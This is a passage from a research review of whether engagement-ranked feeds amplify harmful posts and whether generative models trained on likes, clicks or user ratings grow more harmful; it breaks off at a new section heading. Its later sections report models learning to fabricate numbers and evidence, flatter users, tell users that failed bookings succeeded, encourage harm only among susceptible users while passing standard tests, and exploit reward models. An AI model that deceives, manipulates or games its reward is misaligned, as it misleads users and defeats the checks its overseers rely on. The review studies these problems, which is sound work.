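Other studies find that ranking favours provocative posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that accounts posting more agitating content gained visibility in Twitter's ranked feed before the company became X. Accounts that received attention from Elon Musk, its owner, also gained visibility, and researchers cannot fully separate the two causes using the data. During the 2024 US election, researchers compared three feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network, including one they designed to copy the engagement ranking of larger platforms. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that this feed amplified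 outrage and political content. The researchers knew what the ranking optimised for because they built it, whereas nobody outside X or Meta knows this about those companies' feeds.

Ranking amplifies more extreme accounts for some users but not others. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking made far-left accounts about 22% more visible to far-left participants who followed them. For participants nearer the centre-left, the ranking seemed to make accounts further to the left about 10% less visible, though the margin of error included no effect.

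### Where ranking reduced the harm

Ranking can reduce how much people see of some kinds of content. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, academics working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. The change reduced engagement, substantially altered the political content people saw, and increased the share of untrustworthy content on both platforms. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a study of 243 Twitter/X users, similarly found that the ranked feed showed people less news than the chronological feed, and that the news it did show came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources.

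One reason may be that a chronological feed gives each account views in proportion to how often it posts, so an unreliable site that posts fifty links a day gets fifty chances to be seen. Ranking can reduce this advantage even without a penalty for poor quality. Whether ranking "amplifies" or "reduces" something therefore depends on the feed it is compared with, and the familiar chronological feed is not a neutral baseline.

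The closest test of borderline content also gives a mixed result. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) used data on what users saw in November 2021 to study insults, targeted cursing and other potentially abusive posts that broke no rule. People with ranked timelines saw such posts at a slightly lower rate than people with chronological ones, but they saw more of them in total because they viewed more posts.

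For example, suppose a user with a chronological feed views 100 posts a day and 2% are marginally abusive. If ranking lowers the rate to 1.9% but keeps the user scrolling through 130 posts, the daily number rises from 2 to about 2.5, an increase of about a quarter, even though abusive posts make up a smaller share of the feed. Bandy and Lazovich also found that the most active users had the highest rates and totals, so the extra exposure was concentrated among them.

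This result is evidence against the claim that ranking gives borderline content a larger share of views, at least for verbal abuse on Twitter in 2021. We can't infer from it what ranking for engagement alone would have done, because a platform's ranking may also include penalties for abuse. For people who receive abuse or read a lot of it, the total amount may matter more than its share of views.

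### How quickly TikTok feeds drift

TikTok has no simple chronological version of its main feed to use as a baseline, so researchers often study it with sock-puppet audits, in which they run scripted accounts and record what the feed shows them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) ran 68 such accounts through US servers, most in September 2025 and a few in January 2026. Each account first searched for videos on an assigned topic and watched 25 of them. A day later, it began scrolling through the main feed for up to an hour a day. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interests, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that did and skipped the rest.

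The results varied greatly by topic. In accounts that began with US politics alone, political videos rose to between 60% and 80% of the feed soon after the first day and remained common. Eight such accounts received 5,117 political videos in total, compared with 126 vaccine videos for the eight that began with vaccines and 6 climate change videos for the eight that began with climate change. All of these accounts also liked any cooking videos that appeared. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after about five days. Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos received an average of two vaccine videos in 15 days.

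Popularity alone does not explain the difference, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were used a similar number of times. TikTok may suppress topics where misinformation is common, but an outside audit can't confirm this. Another group of accounts started with an interest in cooking as well as a divisive topic, and cooking dominated their feeds whatever the topic was, including politics. Political videos can fill a new account's feed within days if it shows an interest in politics, but one additional harmless interest may be enough to prevent this.

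This audit doesn't measure amplification either. The accounts watched every political video in full, liked it and bookmarked it, so the feed was matching their apparent preferences. Real users send weaker and more contradictory signals. TikTok may also treat new accounts differently from old ones, and the researchers tested only one neutral topic, which turned out to be very popular.

Such an audit is hard to repeat because both the supply of videos and the recommender keep changing. Earlier audits, from around the 2024 US election, found that TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos. When Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts that liked both sides equally, the feed favoured videos critical of the right. They suggest that US events at the time may explain this. Both findings could be correct for their dates, so it is risky to treat either as a stable property of TikTok.

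### What exposure does to people

Ranking might increase views of hostile posts without affecting the people who see them. Piccardi and colleagues tested for such effects on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Their browser extension intercepted participants' ranked feeds and moved hostile or antidemocratic political posts up or down. The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline, and 1,256 people completed it.

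Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party before and after the experiment, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91% and made participants 2.1 degrees warmer. Participants became 2.5 degrees colder when hostile posts were moved up, which raised exposure by 23%. Both effects have wide margins of error, from barely above zero to more than 4 degrees. The researchers compare the effects to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. Oddly, the small increase in exposure had as much effect as the large reduction. The posts moved up came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics, which may have made them more persuasive.

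In surveys placed inside the feed, anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, but the follow-up survey showed no lasting change in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though they note that a larger study might detect a small effect on engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, by contrast, found that people spent less time on platforms when toxic posts disappeared. The two experiments involved different posts and ran for different lengths of time.

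Experiments that switched people's whole feeds had mixed results. The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on several issues, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Moving people from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party.

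Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and users who left it kept following the same accounts as before. Turning the ranking off therefore doesn't undo its past influence, which might also explain why the 2020 trials found no effect. But the experiment cannot rule out that people who had chosen a chronological feed beforehand respond differently from those who had not.

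There is also some evidence of a similar, smaller feedback loop among people, in which the posts they see affect what they write. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, users' own posts became less toxic.

### Which harms the evidence covers

The evidence for higher engagement, for extra views from ranking and for harm to users comes from different kinds of content, but people often treat the three as a single finding.

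| Kind of content | More engagement? | Larger share of views under ranking? | Effect on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images short of nudity | Facebook said so, without figures | No direct test | No direct test |
| Insults and other toxic posts | Yes, in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Slightly smaller share but higher total on Twitter, in Bandy and Lazovich | People who saw fewer wrote less toxic posts |
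| Hostile political posts | Mixed | Yes on Twitter, in Milli and colleagues | Small changes in warmth towards opponents, in Piccardi and colleagues |
| Unreliable news | Yes, according to Dolan | Smaller share on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 | No change in attitudes in the 2020 trials |
| Vaccine and climate misinformation | Some evidence for health content in general | Faded from TikTok accounts, but with no comparison feed | No direct test |
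| Graphic violence and staged cruelty | Covered only by Facebook's general claim | No direct test | No direct test |

Only some of this evidence concerns borderline content in the strict sense. Bandy and Lazovich's marginal posts qualify by definition, as do tweets that Twitter labelled but left up, but most angry political tweets do not. A furious post about tax policy may be divisive without coming close to breaking a rule. Milli and colleagues' results support the idea that ranking can favour what provokes people over what they say they want. They are weaker evidence about sexual images or gore, because people may look away from those.

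### From human posts to generated ones

The experiments used feeds from 2020 to 2024, when people still made most posts. Pecher and colleagues' later audit sorted videos by topic and political stance but did not separate AI-generated ones from the rest. How far the findings apply to generated content therefore has to be argued separately for each step in the reasoning.

The findings about ranking should carry over best to AI-generated content. A recommender that scores posts by predicted reactions should treat a generated video like a filmed one if people react to both in the same way, unless the platform has a rule about AI content. If a generated cartoon is cruel and draws replies from people who object to it, a ranking formula that weights replies heavily would promote it, just as it promotes an angry tweet.

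Findings about engagement are less certain to apply to AI-generated posts, because people may react differently when they know or suspect that a post is generated. A hostile political tweet probably draws engagement partly because a real opponent wrote it, while a sexualised image or a scene of cruelty may hold attention whoever made it. If so, the findings should transfer least easily to political hostility, which researchers have studied most, and most easily to sexualised or cruel content, on which there are the fewest experiments.

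An account that uses a generator can post every few minutes, which would crowd its followers' chronological feeds. Ranking might then reduce the share of generated content compared with a chronological feed, yet still favour the most provocative generated posts.

All of these experiments also leave out most of creators' response to ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that if people have already learned to write the tweets that ranking promotes, those tweets will appear in the chronological timeline too, so comparing the two timelines will understate ranking's effect. Creators using AI generators can adapt in hours, so such a comparison could understate the effect even more.

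## Do generative models trained on audience reactions become more harmful?

Researchers have trained language models on likes, votes or thumbs-up ratings to test whether the models learn to make harmful content when audiences reward it. Harmful output usually increased after training, but in the experiment closest to a social media feed, the main harm rose in one model and fell in the other.

### Training a model to win likes

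El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For the posts, the model read a CNN or Daily Mail article and wrote about it, with instructions to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20 characters in the audience. The paper's two sample profiles are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two posts about the same article, wrote down some thoughts and chose which post to like.

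El and Zou used these choices to train the models in two ways. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. The model writes two posts about an article, along with its reasoning for each.
2. The 20 characters vote.
3. The researchers discard the losing post.
4. They train the model to reproduce the winning post and the reasoning behind it.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character wrote about the two posts. If several characters complain that a post is vague, the model learns more from those complaints than from a lost vote.

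The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new articles. GPT-4o checked each post for "disinformation", defined as any number or quantitative claim that did not appear in the article. This definition includes correct figures from other sources but misses false claims that aren't quantitative. For example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the model trained with text feedback wrote that it had killed 80. GPT-4o also checked for posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts, and ran similar checks on the pitches and campaign statements.

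| Share of outputs with the problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Posts: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Campaigns: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
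| Campaigns: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation rate, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The same training cut Llama's rate by 29%, but Llama still invented numbers more often than Qwen at every stage. A platform could therefore have reduced invented numbers more by choosing Qwen than by avoiding the training. After text feedback, unsafe encouragement rose by three or four posts per 1,024.

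The gains in popularity were modest too. After text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The "7.5% engagement boost" in the paper's abstract is this margin over 50%, not an increase in likes or watch time on a feed.

Qwen's disinformation rose by more than the voting alone would explain. Even if posts with invented numbers won every vote, picking one winner from each pair would only about double their share, from 1.66% to about 3.3%. Both trained versions of Qwen exceeded that. Training may have taught Qwen a more vivid style that makes it more likely to invent figures, or part of the increase may be chance. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, which shows how consistent the judge was, but not how much the rates would vary if they retrained the models.

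El and Zou's experiment tests whether a generator responds to engagement, not whether a feed amplifies the result. It did not simulate a recommender. Every character saw both posts, so popular posts did not gain a larger audience. If a feed did favour invented numbers, the two effects would multiply. With an engagement ratio of 1.2 and five rounds of ranking, posts with invented numbers would go from 1.66% of posts supplied to 4.0% of posts shown, or from 4.79% to 11%.

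The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with profiles that gave only a character's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The trained models again won more likes, but disinformation in posts fell in three of the four cases. After rejection fine-tuning, for example, Llama won 55% of comparisons against its untrained version, and its disinformation rate dropped from 5.9% to 4.4%.

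Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased with both audiences. El and Zou suggest that these appeal to people of all backgrounds, while the appeal of disinformation may depend on a reader's worldview and experience, which the shorter profiles left out.

### Heavier training and more fabrication

A later experiment on persuasion found a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. One model played a prosecutor, and another played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three messages. The prosecutor's reward came almost entirely from raising that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify than in an open-ended debate.

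The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With a juror whose probability of conviction began at 10%, Qwen3-8B raised that probability by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, neither of which was part of the training.

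Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. But the reward, like watch time in a ranked feed, did not distinguish a sound argument from invented evidence, so training could favour whichever was easier to find.

These results suggest that the low rates in El and Zou's experiment might not stay low under heavier training. El and Zou made a single pass through their training data and chose between only two posts at a time. But the tasks are too different to compare directly. The prosecutor had to move a reluctant juror towards one conclusion, while a post about the French Open only has to be more likeable than another post on the same topic.

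Teaching the models what counts as misleading did not reliably stop them from using misleading tactics. Detailed guidance and examples of honest persuasion reduced these tactics at first, but the models soon returned to them when the reward depended only on persuasion. In another test, Wei, Desai and colleagues trained the models to recognise fabricated evidence. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but used misleading tactics about as often as before. Penalising those tactics in the reward cut their use by more than half, but the resulting models were less persuasive than those trained without a penalty.

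### Learning which users reward harm

El and Zou trained their models to please the majority of the audience. A model that has information about each user can also learn to treat a small minority differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a chatbot built on Llama-3-8B.

Simulated users gave the chatbot's replies positive or negative ratings. The researchers trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. They used four settings:

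- **Therapy:** users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as steal or abuse drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics:** the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

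In these tests, every simulated user was open to manipulation, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic for therapy. They therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users susceptible and the rest rewarding sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background descriptions, even when those descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

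A feed that generates items for each user could learn the same behavior if its model had access to each user's history. Suppose that 2% of users receive harmful items half the time and everyone else receives none. Only 1% of all items would be harmful, and an average across users would hide the high rate among those few. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often failed to detect what the chatbot had learned. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores matched those of the untrained model.

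The researchers tried to fix the problem by adding conventional safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total. The chatbot then did better on the standard tests, but its behaviour in the therapy setting barely improved. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

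In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter had classified as harmless. A platform that screens its training data the same way could have the same problem.

Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harm, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are. They reply that a model needs only a few of them to learn harmful behaviour. They also say that repeated trials with real people would have been very expensive, and perhaps unethical in settings like these.

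### Reactions from real users

The best-known case involving real users is OpenAI's update of 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

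OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. By Sunday 27 April, live use had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

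Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

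The episode shows that a large commercial model can become more harmful after training that includes real users' ratings, and that users in a trial may not object. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish separate results for each, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Meta ran a more controlled experiment on its own chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much this prediction counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave the prediction the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version that gave it none. Since users normally gave a heart to about one reply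 in 1,000, this is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

The replies became bubblier, and when training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained on hearts also scored lower for safety and helpfulness than the version trained without them. One likely reason is that users seldom reward refusals, so the reward model sometimes marked down justified ones. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, with little effect. The safety scores came from another reward model, so they do not measure how many replies were harmful.

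This result weakens the objection that models become more harmful only when trained on the reactions of simulated audiences. But a heart is a deliberate sign of approval, and training on watch time, which is not, could be worse.

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) came closest to training on a real social feed. They trained a very small model to write posts about news articles, using engagement data from the social network Bluesky. A repost counted for nine points, a reply for four and a like for one, and they adjusted each post's score for its author's usual engagement. To avoid publishing thousands of trial posts, they rewarded the model for writing posts that resembled successful old ones.

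Krishnan and Evans tested the model on six prompts and assessed whether its posts were complete, well formatted, engaging and free of repetition, but they did not measure harm. They warn that training on engagement alone can produce clickbait and say their first reward function had this problem, but they give no figures. Their code gives refusals the same penalty as gibberish, so a model would lose points for declining to write a dangerous post.

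### Harm that was already there

Behaviour blamed on audience reactions may come from earlier training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. Most of it was already present after the models had learned from example answers. The next stage, which many researchers had considered the main cause, taught the models to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. It increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

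This suggests that a model like GPT-4o would still be somewhat sycophantic without the thumbs-up signal. But Yang and colleagues studied training on prepared pairs of answers, not live reactions from users, so their result does not rule out thumbs-up data as a cause. It does show why researchers need to test a model before they train it on reactions, as El and Zou did.

Competition may also lead models to mislead without extra training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents in a simulated market that was not designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. If a platform asks a model to write posts that beat a rival's, some of the harm may come from the request rather than what the model has learned from its audience.

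Engagement can also affect a model by shaping the text it learns from, even when it isn't used as a reward. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, gave four models further training on either short, popular tweets or long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. On one test of whether models follow harmful instructions, where a higher score means more risk, Llama 3 8B scored 61 out of 100 before this training, 68 after the long, unpopular tweets and 89 after the short, popular ones.

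Training on social media posts may do models some harm whether or not the posts are popular. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but that posts from Reddit had a similar effect. Xing and colleagues partly control for this because both of their datasets consisted of tweets. However, the popular tweets were much shorter, so the gap between 68 and 89 may be partly due to length.

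### Simulated audiences, model judges and small models

El and Zou checked one of their results with real people by showing 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 participants. The participants preferred the description written by Llama after text feedback in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the model's result with the simulated audience. El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent, but each participant made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest.

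The check covered only sales and measured how appealing the descriptions were, not whether people preferred the misleading ones. El and Zou argue that the check supports using simulated audiences more generally. They also acknowledge that real users might know more about a subject and punish fabrication, which could reduce the harm. For example, a wrong death toll might put off someone who had already read about the Quetta bombing.

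Models that simulate people may also be too easy to please. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) warns that they tend to agree too readily, and cites evidence that GPT-4 is more trusting than humans. A simulated audience like this could reward false or manipulative content that real people would reject. It could also miss harmful content that appeals to people but not to models, because a model like GPT-4o-mini can predict which post a user would like but isn't drawn to shocking content the way people are.

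Using models as judges adds another source of error. In El and Zou's comparison, GPT-4o agreed with human judgments on 18 of 20 posts for disinformation, but it missed four of the ten posts that contained unsafe encouragement. These samples are too small to show that the judge is accurate enough to reliably detect a change from 1.6% to 1.9%. In the Old Bailey experiment, the same model acted as juror and checked for fabrications, so it might have missed the same fabrications in both roles. But an increase from one fabricated claim to more than six is too large to attribute to a few judging errors.

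Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, but the effect also appeared in some larger ones. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters, over three times the size of their main one, and the GPT-4o episode involved a leading commercial model. In the simulated market, more capable models were no less likely to mislead. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini to write posts, which produced small and inconsistent gains in likes, but they did not report harm rates for it. OpenAI's training service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the one that rewarded likes on social media.

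All of these experiments trained models that write text. A video generator rewarded for watch time could start to show more cruelty or sexualised images without making any false claims, so a check for invented numbers would miss the change.

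## How far do deployed products already close the loop?

Some large platforms already train generators on audience reactions. The two clearest cases are in advertising. Meta trained a model to write ads using click rates, and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou has a system that makes video ads to fit users' predicted interests. Feeds of AI videos, such as OpenAI's Sora app and Meta's Vibes, also combine a generator with a recommender, but OpenAI and Meta do not mention training the video generator on views or likes when they describe these feeds.

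The table orders the products from the loosest connection to the closest.

| Product | How generator and feed connect | Do reactions train the generator? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any generator whose output people upload elsewhere | Creators carry files from one to the other | No | Common |
| Sora app (OpenAI) | One company ran both | OpenAI did not mention it | Closed in April 2026 |
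| Vibes (Meta) | One company runs both | Unclear | Available in some regions |
| AdLlama (Meta) | Developers trained the generator on ad clicks | Yes, in a single round | Tested on live ads in 2024 |
| Recommendation-as-Generation (Kuaishou) | The system makes ads to fit predicted interests | Yes, repeatedly | Deployed for ads |

### Feeds made only of AI videos

Every clip in the Sora feed came from OpenAI's own generator. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes a ranking meant to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. The ranking also favoured clips from people the user was connected to. Users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for, and parents could turn off personalisation for their teenagers.

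Most of the signals were familiar. OpenAI said it might consider views, likes, comments and requests to see less of something, along with the author's follower count and the results of safety checks. It said it might also use the user's ChatGPT history unless the user turned this off. A less common signal was the remix, a clip that a user makes by altering someone else's. OpenAI wanted to predict which clips a user would like to "see and riff off of". It did not publish the weights given to each signal, so outsiders could not tell whether a remix counted for more than a view.

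Ranking for remixes could avoid one problem with ranking for watch time. Someone who winces at a cruel cartoon but watches to the end probably won't remix it. If most viewers behave like this, the engagement ratio r for cruel clips will be lower when the platform counts remixes than when it counts seconds watched.

But a remix also adds a clip to the supply, so remixing can increase the share of popular kinds of clip without any help from the ranking. Suppose a feed holds 100 clips, one of them borderline, and shows each clip to 100 people. Viewers make four remixes of the borderline clip and two of each of the others. If the remixes resemble their originals and pass the filter, the feed now holds 302 clips, five of them borderline, and the borderline share has risen from 1% to 1.7%.

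OpenAI checked clips both when users made them and when they appeared in the feed. Besides illegal or graphic material, it could keep out clips that criticised someone's appearance, encouraged unhealthy dieting, glorified depression or existed mainly as engagement bait. Automated tools scanned the feed, and staff reviewed user reports and looked for what the tools had missed. OpenAI said it would be strict in advance where the risks were highest and otherwise rely on reports and removals.

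These rules address borderline content by letting a platform keep a clip out of the feed even if the generator was allowed to make it. But the rules also have a threshold of their own, and some clips will fall just within it. OpenAI published error rates for its generation filters in the Sora 2 system card, but gave none when it described the feed rules. The feed philosophy is therefore much better evidence of what OpenAI intended than of what users saw.

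Nobody can run new tests on that feed now, because OpenAI closed the app and website about a month after announcing the decision on 24 March 2026. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other developers use the model, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a narrower focus and a shortage of computing power, so the closure of the best-documented AI video feed is little evidence of whether it was safe.

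Meta's Vibes has lasted longer. It began in 2025 as a feed inside the Meta AI app, and Meta said at launch that the feed would "become more personalized over time". Meta later tested a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico after what it called "strong early traction", as Social Media Today reported. At the start of December 2026, Meta still offered Vibes in both apps, though not in every region.

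Much less is public about how Vibes orders its clips. As of April 2026, Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* linked to descriptions of 30 systems, including the ones that suggest Facebook groups and dating profiles, but none for Vibes. Vibes may well rank clips by predicted engagement, as Meta's other feeds do, but that is a guess.

It is also unclear how much reactions on Vibes affect the generator. After making a remix, a user can rate Meta AI's work with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Meta says it uses people's interactions with its AIs to improve them, and that it uses the kinds of content people view across its products to personalise their interactions with AI. Those terms could allow Meta to train the video generator on ratings, or to let a user's viewing history influence what the generator makes for that user, but neither statement shows that Meta does so for Vibes clips.

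Some accounts on Vibes are AI profiles, which Meta allows to post to the feed and gain followers. Dorn (2025) asked in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether the TikTok format could work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. If the operator of an AI profile let software choose each prompt based on the view counts of earlier clips, the supply of clips could adapt to engagement without a human creator or any retraining of the generator.

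Users can also share remixes from Vibes to their other profiles. On Facebook, a shared clip goes through the platform's own checks and ranking, which Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes, so its generator is no more closely connected to the feed than the tool used to make any other upload.

Meta has since used the same design for games. In July 2026 it launched Pocket, an app in which people describe a small game, an AI writes the code, and others find the result in a social feed. The games respond to touch and can use the player's camera and photos, according to *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences* (Gangwar, 2026). Pocket reached the United States in August, according to *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available* (Bonk, 2026). Games are probably harder to check than videos, because a filter can scan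 a whole video before anyone sees it, while what a game shows depends partly on what the player does.

### An ad writer trained on clicks

In Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Meta describe a generator whose parameters did change in response to engagement. The generator, AdLlama, is a language model with 7 billion parameters that rewrites ads. A bookshop might type in an invitation to spend the weekend with a new book, and the model would suggest other ways of putting it. The first version of Meta's tool, released in November 2023, had learned to write by imitating selected examples. For AdLlama, Meta added training based on clicks:

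1. The researchers collected past ads for which advertisers had written several texts but kept the image, the title and the target audience the same. Each text had at least 2,000 views. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as the better one, which gave about 7 million pairs.
2. They trained a reward model to give the better text in each pair a higher score.
3. The language model wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring text more likely.

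The reward model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

chance that text A gets the higher click rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If text A scores 1.2 and text B scores 0.7, the reward model gives A about a 62% chance of being the better text. On pairs it had not seen before, the model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes it unreliable on any single pair, but a small advantage over guessing can still raise the click rate across many ads.

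In the last step, the researchers trained the language model to maximise

predicted score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. If the trained model is four times as likely as the original to write a particular text, that text adds the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, to the average. The numbers β and α set how heavily drift and length count. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

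The drift penalty discourages strange text, but it is a weak safeguard against misleading text. In an ad for tea, a model could change "may help you sleep" to "helps you sleep" and incur little penalty, because the wording barely changes. Length was easy to penalise because anyone can count words, but Meta would need a way to measure exaggeration before it could penalise that too.

Even with these penalties, the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training reliably raised the scores, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. This is another example of Goodhart's law, this time in a commercial product. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings to choose a version from before the decline. Those checks can catch an ad that reads badly, but a fluent ad that overstates what a product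 does could pass both.

Meta tested AdLlama on live ads from 16 February to 25 April 2024, randomly giving 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, p = 0.0296). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%. Both groups had an AI writing tool and the two models had the same base, so the trial is a fairly direct test of what training on clicks adds.

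Before the public saw AdLlama's suggestions, advertisers could ignore them, edit them or choose up to five versions to run. This is a real check, since advertisers have reputations to protect. But they also want clicks, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they liked its suggestions. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later reward model could also take into account how likely advertisers are to select a text. The model would then learn to write text that advertisers approve, which might make their approval a weaker check.

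The loop also ran only once. AdLlama's reward model learned from ads people had written, and the results of AdLlama's own ads did not go back into its training during the trial. Jiang and colleagues propose repeating the process with those results so that the model could find styles no advertiser had tried.

The AdLlama researchers analysed clicks, views, and the number of ads and versions that advertisers created. They did not report whether AdLlama's ads made more false claims, broke Meta's advertising rules more often or drew more complaints. They used the click rate as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal, but an ad can attract clicks with a false promise about the product. When El and Zou trained a Llama model of similar size to please simulated buyers, misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose slightly. We can't tell from the published results whether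 the same thing happened on Facebook.

### Ads made to fit predicted interests

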